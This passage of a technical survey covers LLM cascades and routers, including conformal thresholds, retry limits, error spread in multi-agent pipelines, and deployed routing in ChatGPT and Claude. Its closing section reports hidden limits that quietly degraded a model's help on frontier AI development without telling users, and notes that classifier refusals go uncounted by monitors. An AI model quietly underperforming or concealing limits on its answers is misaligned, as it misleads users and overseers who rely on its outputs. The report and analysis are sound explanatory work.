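Probes seem to become less accurate when a model reasons for longer. Averaged over three mathematics sets, the chance that the probe ranked a solved problem above a failed one fell from 78% at low reasoning to 64% at high. Much of that drop comes from the 30-question competition, where the model failed only about two questions at the high setting. There was no drop on the 5,000-problem set. However, the figure also fell from 79% to 69% on nearly 3,000 other competition problems, so the effect is probably real for some kinds of problem.

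An operator needs access to a model's internal activity to use a probe, which rules out most models sold through an online service.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Whatever the signal, someone has to choose a threshold. Conformal methods choose it from labelled examples in a way that guarantees a limit on errors. *CARE* (2026) sets out the theorem behind one version, conformal risk control. Applied to a cascade, it works as follows:

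1. Collect n requests with known answers and run the small model on them.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers it would accept, k.
3. Use the most permissive threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the chosen limit.

On average, at most a share α of new requests will then end with an accepted wrong answer. The added 1 allows for an error on the next request. With 500 examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through up to 24 wrong answers. At the same limit, with fewer than 19 examples, no threshold qualifies, even one that lets through no wrong answers. *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate for a system that answers questions about Bangladeshi labour law. The gate rejects every claim if no threshold qualifies. In the paper's test, its false-accept rate was 8.1%, within the 10% limit.

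The guarantee requires new requests to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that both come from the same unchanging source. A new kind of customer or an updated model can break this assumption. The number of errors must also never rise as the threshold becomes stricter.

*RouteNLP* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds on average over all requests, not for each one. A system could keep its overall error rate below 5% while making far more errors on legal questions than on simple ones. The error rate also depends on the denominator. In the worked cascade, wrong answers that the checker accepts make up 9% of all requests but 12% of accepted answers.

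A threshold can also control the wrong quantity. RouteNLP sets its threshold so that about 95% of *correct* answers pass, and presents this as limiting accepted errors to 5% of requests. The checker in the worked example also passes 95% of correct answers, yet it accepts wrong answers on 9% of requests. Passing most correct answers limits unnecessary escalation, but limiting accepted errors requires counting the wrong answers that pass.

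Errors can add up in longer cascades because each check can let some through. If two stages each accept wrong answers on up to 5% of all requests, the total could reach 10%. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that existing guarantees do not show how separate checks at each stage can control the risk of the whole system.

Trying many thresholds or routers on the same examples weakens the guarantee further, unless the method corrects for the number of candidates. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, one method with this correction approved a router in 78.4% of cases, and 0.12% of the approved routers then broke a limit. Approving the cheapest router that passed led to a far higher rate of broken limits.

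### Requests that no model can answer

If both models are certain to fail, q and p are both zero and escalation gains nothing. A signal based only on doubt about the first answer is strongest on these requests, so a controller that relies on it escalates them first. In the worked cascade, 63 of the 245 escalated requests end in a second wrong answer.

Pishehvar and colleagues ran into this problem in a small pilot on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and works. The small model answered 12% correctly and the large one 28%, and both failed on the remaining 72%. The large model therefore also failed on more than four-fifths of the questions the small model got wrong. The team abandoned the test because the models lacked the facts. A search tool would probably help more than a larger model, so a controller should consider other kinds of component before escalating to a more expensive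 model.

At some point nothing is left to try. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes the standard design, in which the last model has nowhere to pass a request and discards it if its confidence is too low. Whether to answer or abstain depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a right answer is worth 1, an honest "I don't know" is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs h, answering is better when

p > h / (1 + h)

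With h = 2, as in the game Ghosh and colleagues used, the model should answer only if it is more than two-thirds sure. With h = 9, it needs to be 90% sure. The hard part is recognising requests that no model can handle before paying to try them all. Switchcraft missed nearly all such requests on a new benchmark.

### Stalled tasks and spent budgets

A cascade normally waits for a complete answer before it decides. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for escalating partway through. If finishing the small model's answer would cost a further r, stopping now saves that money, so the rule becomes

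q − p > λ(c − r)

p is the current estimate of the probability that the unfinished answer will be right. Shaikh's full solution includes the benefit of waiting for more evidence, which this formula ignores. Shaikh also proves that the calibration error in p limits the loss from a poor estimate, and argues that improving the estimate matters more than refining the rule. In a test with two Qwen coding models, escalating partway through an answer did better than waiting for the full answer, at the same cost.

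In a task with many tool calls, a controller can use the calls to detect that an agent is stuck. Khalil's *Auto-Router* describes a routing feature of LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many providers' models. With the example settings, the router moves a task to a stronger model if the newest call has been repeated, or has failed, at least three times in the last six calls. The rule starts from the newest call so that it does not escalate an agent that was stuck earlier but has since found another approach.

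Khalil gives no measured results. The rule may miss an agent that slightly rewords a useless search each time, and it may wrongly flag one that repeatedly checks whether a long job has finished. One of the two message formats the router reads has no error flag, so the router can detect only repetition there. The router checks again at every turn and returns the task to the cheaper model once the task no longer looks stuck, so a hard task could switch back and forth between the two models. Keeping a task on one model would prevent this, but LiteLLM does not allow that setting together with stall detection.

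A limit on calls, money or time stops an agent that keeps trying new things without making progress, which pattern rules can miss. The controller should reserve part of this budget to report what it has done. Before it reaches the limit, it should compare the remaining cost with the remaining chance of success. Having already spent 40 cents on a task is no reason to spend another 40 cents on a 5% chance of success.

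### Bounded retries

A retry makes sense if the failure was temporary, but not if it has a permanent cause such as a missing permission. Suppose a call has just failed, and there is an 80% chance that the cause is temporary, in which case each retry works 60% of the time. Otherwise, no retry will work. The first retry has a 48% chance of success. If retries keep failing, the chance drops to 37% for the second, 23% for the third and 12% for the fourth, because each failure makes a permanent fault more likely. The controller should stop retrying when the expected benefit of another try no longer justifies the time and money it takes, or when another component is more likely to succeed. With these numbers, two or three retries are a reasonable limit.

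Waiting longer before each retry gives an overloaded service time to recover, and varying the wait at random stops many agents from retrying at the same moment. Attempts also multiply across layers. If a tool, the agent that calls it and the controller above them each make up to three attempts, one request can lead to 27 calls. Letting only one layer retry is safer.

LabourCrew limits its retries. Two agents argue opposite sides of a legal question, and if exactly one of them fails in the first round, the supervisor reruns only that agent. The supervisor can ask for more evidence until it has used a fixed number of rounds. The system then writes its answer from whatever it has and marks any missing side.

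Repeating an operation also has to be safe. Reading a file twice or setting a price to $50 twice does no harm, but adding $50 to an account twice does. Escalation carries the same risk, since a stronger model that restarts the task may resend an email the first model already sent. The controller should give the stronger model a record of completed actions and use idempotency keys where components accept them. A retry also doesn't undo a wrong value that an earlier step saved for other components to use.

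### Circuit breakers and limits on escalation

A retry limit protects one task. A circuit breaker protects the whole system when a component fails for everyone. It normally has three states:

- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** after too many failures, such as half of the last 20 calls, it blocks all calls for a set time and the controller uses a fallback.
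- **Half-open:** it lets one trial call through, then closes if the call succeeds and opens again if it fails.

Suppose a search service is down, each call takes ten seconds to time out, and every task tries three times. At 100 tasks a minute, the system makes 300 useless calls a minute and each task spends 30 seconds waiting. A circuit breaker that blocks calls for 30 seconds at a time would cut this to one or two trial calls a minute. But the breaker reacts only to failures it can count, so it won't block a service that quickly returns wrong data unless an independent check reports those errors to it.

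The fallback must be able to handle the extra work. If a breaker blocks the small model and sends every request to the strong one, the cost in the worked example rises from 3.45 to 10 units per request. A change in the checker can also raise costs. If it starts rejecting 60% of answers instead of 24.5%, the average cost doubles to 7 units, and above 90% the cascade costs more than the strong model alone.

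A cap on the share of escalated requests limits spending, but a simple daily quota favours requests that arrive first. Raising λ as the budget runs down is fairer because it reserves the remaining escalations for the requests that would gain most from them. A separate limit on escalations within each task prevents two components from passing the task back and forth.

### Handing over to a person

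The escalation rule also applies to people, who are the most expensive component. Some decisions need a person regardless of the probabilities, such as an irreversible payment or a request the system has no authority to approve. For other decisions, the operator has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 tasks a day need a person. A sensitive trigger catches 18 of them but also flags 10% of the other tasks, for a total of 116 cases. Reviewing them takes nearly ten hours at five minutes each, which is about how long people spent on the cases that Reboot passed to them. A stricter trigger catches 14 and flags 2% of the others, for about 34 cases and under three hours of review. If the heavier load makes reviewers rush and miss a third of the 18 real problems, they find only 12, fewer than the 14 caught by the stricter trigger.

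Other components can reduce this load by handling routine failures first, as another agent did with most of Reboot's escalations. The person who receives a case needs to know what the system has tried, which actions it has completed and what they have to decide. The operator must decide in advance what happens if nobody replies. If an action is irreversible, the safe default is usually not to take it and to tell the user that the task is waiting.

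## How far does one wrong choice spread through a system?

Retries and escalation help only if the system detects a failure. When a controller picks the wrong component and accepts its answer, the mistake passes to every component that uses that answer.

The simplest way to estimate the effect of wrong choices is to treat a task as a chain of stages that fail independently, where any single mistake ruins the result. If each stage is right 95% of the time, a five-stage chain succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and a ten-stage chain about 60%. For a five-stage chain to succeed 95% of the time, each stage would have to be right about 99% of the time.

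Real systems depart from this estimate, partly because components often have the same blind spots, especially if they run on the same model. This can help a chain, because if all five stages failed on the same 5% of tasks, the chain would succeed on the other 95%. But shared blind spots do harm when one component checks another. Suppose a worker gets 10% of tasks wrong. A checker that catches 80% of these mistakes lets through errors on 2% of tasks. If the checker shares the worker's blind spots and catches only 40%, errors get through on 6%.

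Later stages may also accept earlier outputs with too little checking. A component that works from a wrong number will usually produce a wrong result, however capable it is. Voting also becomes less reliable when agents accept each other's answers. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and work independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if two of them copy the first, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

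Repair works in the opposite direction. Suppose each stage spoils a share h of the correct work it receives and repairs a share r of the mistakes. If p is the chance that the work is correct before a stage, the chance afterwards is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

If each stage has a 5% chance of introducing an error (h) and a 50% chance of repairing an earlier one (r), a five-stage chain succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 77% without repair. As the chain grows, accuracy falls towards zero without repair, but with repair it levels off at r/(r + h), which is also about 91% here.

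### The compounding factor

Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *Planner-as-Router*, define a compounding factor that compares a system's actual failure rate with the rate predicted under independence:

ρ = (1 − actual success rate) / (1 − predicted success rate)

The predicted success rate is the product of the stages' accuracies, with each stage tested separately. A factor above 1 means the system fails more often than predicted. In the example with repair, the factor is about 0.4.

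Their system uses a prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as a planner that splits a request into steps and assigns each one to a small, mid-sized or frontier model. The planner makes all the assignments together, so it can reserve a stronger model for a step that combines several earlier results. The team tested the system on 54 office tasks, such as comparing the software licences a company had bought with those it had assigned. Excluding one type of task that every method failed, the system cost 44% less than using the frontier model for every step. Its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

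A small pilot produced these compounding factors:

| Routing | Predicted success | Actual success | Compounding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 77.5% | 25.0% | 3.33 |
| All frontier | 43.1% | 27.8% | 1.27 |

The two systems failed about equally often, on 75% and 72% of tasks, so almost all of the difference between their factors comes from the predictions. That difference makes errors seem to compound much more when cheaper models do some of the work. The predictions look odd, because a chain of frontier models should not have a much lower predicted success rate than a chain that includes weaker ones. The likely reason is that the two rows cover different sets of tasks, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

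They also point out that the predictions come from standalone tasks, which may be easier than similar steps inside a workflow. If the correct prediction for mixed routing were 30%, its factor would be only 1.07. The mixed-routing figures come from a pilot with 21 tasks, and they treat the result as a hypothesis.

In the main test, using the frontier model only for the first steps gave 28.5% accuracy, while using it only for the last steps gave 25.4%. This gap is consistent with early mistakes doing more damage, but more than half of it comes from database queries that the planner normally left as a single step. When there is only one step, both methods call the same model, so any difference between them must be chance.

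### Faults in a chain of calculations

In the *OrchestraBench* routing test, hand-written rules failed every task with missing or misleading flags. The test ended once the router had chosen, so it does not show how a wrong route would have affected later work.

Chen and colleagues studied how mistakes spread by having one Claude agent work through a chain of arithmetic steps, each using the previous result. They introduced faults through the prompt and compared the agent's numbers with the correct ones. They repeated the test with the same calculation presented as a loan application that passed through four business roles. The table shows how often the final answer was correct, with 30 runs per figure.

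| Fault | Arithmetic | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context is corrupted | 0% | 0% |
| Two sub-agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed in the arithmetic version, the agent did the calculation by hand. This fits the earlier evidence that agents notice explicit errors more often than plausible wrong values. Two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, showed nearly the same pattern. Retrying did not help with the faults at the bottom of the table, because they persisted and the agent repeated its mistake.

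The team then varied the length of the chain and counted how many later stages had wrong results. The tool failure never spread. The table shows the average for the other four faults, then separately for the three at the bottom of the previous table and for ambiguous instructions.

| Stages in the chain | All four faults | Three unrecovered faults | Ambiguous instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.7 |
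| 4 | 1.85 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3.63 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 4.67 | 5 | 3.7 |

Most of this growth follows from the design, in which every stage calculates with the previous result. One wrong number makes all the later numbers wrong, and a longer chain has more later numbers. Three of the four faults always spread to as many stages as they could, which in this set-up was two fewer than the number of stages in the chain.

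Ambiguous instructions corrupted between 63% and 74% of the available stages at every chain length. The agent probably either guessed the instruction correctly at the start or misread it and got everything afterwards wrong. Longer chains did not appear to give it more chances to recover. In less rigid work, a later step may not need the wrong value, or may turn up evidence that contradicts it.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues gave the agent the correct value from before the fault and permission to fix anything that looked wrong. It then recovered from 67% of the faults that did not involve a tool. With the same permission but without the correct value, it recovered from only 8%, no more than usual. A system could therefore benefit from saving verified intermediate results so that later stages can check their inputs against them.

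### Which stages repair mistakes?

Other pipelines correct many of their own mistakes. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied a sequence of three models. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor saw that proposal and worked on the question, and a critic could change the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions about programming, logic and general exam subjects.

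As the planner, GPT-4o got 40% of the exam questions wrong. When GPT-4o was also the executor and critic, the final answer was wrong on 23% of the questions. With Claude as the executor and Gemini as the critic, it was wrong on 9%. In both setups, the later stages corrected more mistakes than they introduced. The mixed team may have done better because its models made different mistakes, or because Claude and Gemini were stronger on these questions.

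A late stage can also introduce mistakes. Gemini alone answered 99% of the programming questions correctly. When two Gemini stages passed their answer to GPT-4o in a simple pipeline, accuracy fell to 72%, close to the 69% GPT-4o scored alone. GPT-4o seems to have replaced many correct answers with its own. A more structured hand-over, which gave each stage a clear record of the earlier work, raised accuracy to 98%. But a stage that accepts earlier answers keeps the wrong ones as well as the correct ones, so a good checker has to distinguish between them.

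Barrak recommends Gemini as the planner, Claude as the executor and GPT-4o as the critic, partly because Claude repaired the most mistakes as an executor (10% of all questions, against 1% for Gemini). However, Claude had more mistakes to repair, because it followed the weak GPT-4o planner in one of its three pipelines, while Gemini followed only Claude or itself. The recommended team makes two more calls than Gemini alone, but it scored the same on the exam and programming questions and slightly lower on logic.

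But adding a reviewer often helps. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) deliberately made some agents produce errors. An extra agent that checked and corrected messages recovered up to 96.4% of these errors. Performance also depended on the team's structure. It fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that could talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other arrangements.

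A reviewer's false alarms can also do damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how LLM agents damage correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. Such damage increases h in the formula above. With r still at 50%, raising h from 5% to 15% lowers a long chain's settling level from 91% to 77%.

Repair is also harder when nobody can quickly verify the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software with long-range planning. Programs can check software output, but there is no correct answer to check a long-range plan against, and early errors affect every later step. Barrak's multiple-choice questions may therefore make repair look easier than it is in open-ended work.

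### When agents trust each other

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) inserted 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems. MetaGPT writes programs in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge sends faulty answers back for correction. Camel pairs two agents that shop on a simulated website. The team took the tasks each system normally solved and measured how many it could still solve with a fault inserted.

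When a fault made the plan impossible to carry out, MetaGPT solved 44% of tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5, while Table-Critic solved over 89% with either model. Jia and colleagues attribute Table-Critic's higher rate to its correction loop, though the two systems also worked on different kinds of task.

Like a loop, a shared message store can help protect a system. When a fault removed important information, MetaGPT, whose agents can look up what is missing in a shared store, solved over 90% of its usual tasks. Camel, whose agents pass information back and forth in sequence, solved about 67%.

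The most destructive fault was an instruction to trust another agent's output without checking it. With this instruction and an inserted error, MetaGPT and Camel solved none of their usual tasks. Table-Critic solved 71% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with the stronger GPT-5, which followed the instruction more faithfully. Operators should therefore avoid prompts that describe earlier work as verified unless it has been.

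Trust also lets a false claim spread through a group discussion. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in much the same way as the spread of an infection. Let s_i(t) be the chance that agent i has accepted the claim by round t. The chance in the next round is

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏_j (1 − βs_j(t))]

The product covers the agents j whose messages agent i receives. β is the chance that one agent that believes the claim convinces a given listener in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. Suppose one of four agents starts with a false claim, all four read each other's messages, and β is 0.37. Each of the other three then has a 37% chance of believing the claim after one round and about a 70% chance after two.

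While few agents believe it, the claim tends to spread if

βρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A), unrelated to the compounding factor, is a number that measures how strongly the network of messages feeds back on itself. It equals 3 for the group of four. It is 0 for any one-way pipeline, yet a wrong value can still travel from the first stage to the last, so the condition is more useful for discussions than for pipelines.

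When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to real runs with several team structures, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and δ from 0 to 0.025, meaning that agents readily accepted the error and almost never abandoned it. The curves fitted well, although a model with two adjustable numbers can match many simple growth curves. The researchers also built a filter that tracks where each claim came from and intervenes when an error starts to spread. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

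Errors may also become harder to spot as they move through a system. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar inserted false numbers at the start of a pipeline. Later stages used them in calculations, then in prose, then in approved conclusions, and the errors became harder to detect with each change. Checking early is probably easier, because a checker at the end would have to trace a conclusion back to the original number.

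### Why agents in teams check less

A mistake can also persist because every agent does its own part and nobody checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between missing more cases and exceeding the cost limit.

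With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the agents instead had to build a news recommender that limited misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how teams of that model will do on another.

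Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of each run. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, discover that it was missing patients, and try to fix the problem once they knew. Across all five models, single agents led by an average of 24 points. Comparing runs with the same testing, discovery and repair behavior reduced the gap to 4 points, so these behaviors statistically explain 84% of the original gap.

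The true share may be lower, because the model that labelled the transcripts was given each run's result. It had to support every label with a quotation, but it may still have been more likely to label problems in bad runs. The same behaviors explained the gap in the recommender task much less clearly.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a document of safety requirements. The document alone made teams somewhat more cautious but did not make them test more. An orchestrator that splits a task among several components should therefore assign responsibility for testing the combined result. All these experiments used Claude models, so other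 models may behave differently.

### Tracing a fault to its source

To prevent a failure from recurring, an operator has to find out where it began. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a primary error, which a component makes by itself, from a propagated error, which comes from a faulty input. The paper is about self-driving cars, but the two kinds of error are just as hard to tell apart in LLM systems. An operator can see from a log that a component's output was wrong, but not which kind of error it was. A bad input does not always cause a bad output, so an earlier mistake may not have caused the later one.

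Barrak's study used a simple rule that assigns each failure to the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired. If the correct answer is A and the planner, executor and critic answer A, C and C, the rule assigns the failure to the executor. If they answer B, C and C, it assigns the failure to the planner, even though the executor rejected the planner's answer and made its own mistake. The rule also requires the correct answer, which a live system usually doesn't have.

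An operator who has no correct answers to compare against can still test whether each component behaves consistently. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) does this by altering an input in a way that should not change certain features of the output. For example, adding fog to a photograph should not make new objects appear in the output. The paper applies this method to a railway inspection system made up of several neural networks.

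Chowdhury and D'Souza warn against blaming the first component that fails such a test, because an earlier one may have made a subtle error that the tests missed. They run many tests and calculate the share of system failures in which each component broke one of its rules. This shows where to look first, but not what caused the failures. If a detector often passes bad data to a classifier, both will have high shares, and repairing the classifier may not help.

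*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) offers a rule for deciding which component is at fault when a system gets stuck in a loop. The planner is at fault if it keeps issuing the same command despite repeated errors, and the executor is at fault if it keeps returning bad results while the planner tries sensible alternatives. This works only if the log contains both the commands and the results.

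The most direct way to test whether a step caused a failure is to correct it, rerun the rest of the task and see whether the outcome changes. Because LLM outputs vary, the operator has to repeat the test and compare the results with uncorrected runs. Testing each step of a 20-step task five times takes 100 partial runs, plus the comparison runs. Some failures also have more than one cause. If an executor returns a wrong total and a checker accepts it, correcting either step would prevent the failure. The operator then has to decide which is easier to improve.

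Several projects try to reduce the work of diagnosing failures. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that records matching logs of normal and faulty runs, but users still have to compare them by hand. In *EAIR* (2026), one agent changes the workflow based on a diagnosis, and another reviews the change before it is tested in an experiment. *Aegis* generated 9,533 runs with labelled faulty agents, because labelling real failures by hand takes a lot of work. A method trained on these artificial faults may do worse on natural ones.

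### What these studies leave unknown about misrouting

Most of these experiments insert a general fault, such as a false statement, a corrupted message or a failed tool. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes other test systems that alter model responses or simulate failures in the services that agents call. Very few change only the controller's choice of component.

One fault in *MAS-FIRE* resembles a controller's wrong choice. It replaces the intended tool with a similar but wrong one, such as a web search instead of a calculator. For this fault and two others involving bad tool calls, the systems reacted in at least 85% of runs and corrected the call whenever they reacted, but some of the tasks still failed. A search result in place of a calculation is fairly easy to notice, but an answer from a model that is too weak for the question may look just like one from a stronger model.

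Misrouting also differs from an inserted error because the wrong component often gives the right answer. If p_best is the best component's chance of success, p_chosen is the chosen component's, and later stages repair a share r of the mistakes, misrouting one step lowers the chance of a correct result by

(p_best − p_chosen) × (1 − r)

For the question about the lease, the strong model had an 85% chance of success and the small model 55%. If later stages repair half of all mistakes, choosing the small model lowers the final success rate from 92.5% to 77.5%, a loss of 15 points. Always inserting a wrong answer at this step would lower the final rate to 50%, a loss of 42.5 points, so an experiment that did this would greatly overstate the harm from misrouting.

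Experiments with a single inserted error can also understate the harm. A controller that misjudges one step because of how that step is worded may misjudge similar steps later in the task. An orchestrator bases its next choice on the results so far, so a wrong answer can lead it to call another unsuitable component. The formula doesn't account for either effect.

A better experiment would replay recorded tasks, force a different component at one step and let the rest of the system run as usual. It would need unchanged replays for comparison, since even fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time in Kraishan's study. Forcing the change early in some replays and late in others would show whether early misrouting does more damage, which none of these studies establishes for learned controllers. The replays would also show how often later stages repair the mistake.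 If later stages rarely repair it, an operator may gain more from better checks than from a better router.

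## What have deployed routers and fallbacks shown?

Evidence about deployed systems comes mostly from company announcements, news reports, outside tests and incident reports. It is less controlled than the experiments, but it covers situations the experiments leave out, such as users who dislike waiting and a provider that switches models on purpose.

### ChatGPT's router

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, included a fast model and slower ones that reasoned before answering. A router in ChatGPT read each query and chose between them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* explains that most users didn't know the models differed, and that many who did couldn't tell which one suited a question. When a message showed signs of psychological distress, the router sent it to a model designed to handle such messages.

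GPT-5's router broke soon after launch. Users complained about simple mistakes in mathematics and geography, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "autoswitcher" had been down for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some queries that should have gone to the reasoning model did not reach it. This looks like a silent failure, because ChatGPT kept answering and users had to infer the fault from the quality of the answers.

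The outage probably doesn't account for all the complaints. Altman also announced changes to the router's decision boundary so that users would get the right model more often, which suggests that it had been choosing badly even when it was running. The fast model was also a smaller advance than the reasoning model. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the outage, the router's choice or the fast model itself had caused it. OpenAI promised to bring back older models, increase access to reasoning, and show more clearly which model had answered.

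Shortly after launch, Altman said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Many people were therefore getting a different kind of answer than before, but these figures don't measure whether the answers were better. Some of the increase may have come from greater access to reasoning.

Four months after the launch, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its $5 plan. They then got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected a reasoning model. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat. An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that sending more queries to expensive models also cost OpenAI money.

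The two explanations are consistent if the router gave too little weight to delay. Suppose reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 90% but takes two minutes longer. Reasoning is then the better choice only for users who would give up less than 5 percentage points of that chance to save a minute. A router trained mainly on correctness would choose reasoning for everyone.

Withdrawing the router also ended the special handling of messages about distress. OpenAI justified this by saying GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks than before. After the December 2025 change, ChatGPT still chose models automatically for Plus and Pro subscribers, and OpenAI said the router might return for free users once the technology improved.

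### Claude's fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a fallback for requests that may involve misuse. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems separate from the main model, check each request, and in Claude's apps an Opus model answers most of the requests they flag. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model, was far better for users than a refusal.

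The classifiers therefore act as a router that sometimes chooses the weaker model. The loss of capability is intended for dangerous requests, but a harmless request that triggers the fallback has been misrouted. The classifiers also check files, search results and other material that the model reads, so a user can trigger a fallback without writing anything that looks risky.

Anthropic has since changed the destinations and extended the system to some Opus models. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table combines the arrangements in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* with those at Fable 5's launch.

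| Requested model | Flagged cybersecurity request | Flagged biology request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

These destinations apply to most Claude apps. Developers who use the API, the interface through which software calls the model, have to set up the fallback themselves.

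### What users and developers are told

The apps show a notice when the model has switched and label the response with the name of the model that answered. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

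Developers get more detail, but only if their software looks for it. The signals in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* are as follows.

| Situation | What the API returns |
|---|---|
| A classifier declines and no fallback is set up | A `stop_reason` of "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" |
| A classifier declines and another model answers | The answering model's name in `model`, a `fallback` block at the point of the switch, and a list of all attempts in `usage.iterations` |
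| A later turn goes straight to the fallback model | The same name and list, but no `fallback` block |
| The fallback model is overloaded | The refusal, with the name of a model to try directly |
| Every model declines | The last model's refusal |

The third case arises because the API keeps a record, for about an hour, of which model took over a conversation. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably decline again, but software that counts only `fallback` blocks will undercount the fallback model's answers.

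The category works like a typed failure state, but a refusal returns HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refused request in a batch is also returned as a success. A monitor or circuit breaker that counts only error codes will miss both.

The same problem affects safety testing. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), normally treats a refusal as an ordinary output, so the task usually scores zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* notes that this looks the same as a real failure at the task. Inspect can therefore be set to turn refusals into errors, and it records which model produced each answer.

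Other mistakes come from setting up the fallback in only some parts of a program. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) points out that every call needs its own fallback setting, including calls from retry buttons and subagents. If one subagent's request is refused, only that subagent moves to the other model, so a team of agents can end up running on two models without the orchestrator choosing this.

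The fallback covers only a classifier's refusal. If the requested model is overloaded or returns a server error, the API passes the error on. An operator needs a separate fallback for these failures and for events like Anthropic's temporary suspension of Fable 5 after its launch.

### The hidden safeguards of June 2026

At launch, Fable 5 answered requests for help with developing frontier LLMs, such as help with training infrastructure, but Anthropic limited how useful these answers were and did not tell the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card disclosed this. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

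Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models without being told. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI argued that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by holding others back while still using its best model for frontier research.

Anthropic changed the policy the day after the launch so that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and the API would give a reason for refusals. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower and cause very few false alarms, which let it release the model sooner. The company called this the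 wrong trade-off and apologised. The change addressed the objection to secrecy but kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop.

A hidden limit is a deliberate silent failure. A controller cannot pass the request to another model if nothing shows that the first one limited its answer. Users who get a poor answer on a related subject also have to wonder whether it was deliberate. The 0.03% figure understates this effect, because the affected requests come mainly from people who build AI systems, and many more people would have had reason to doubt their answers.

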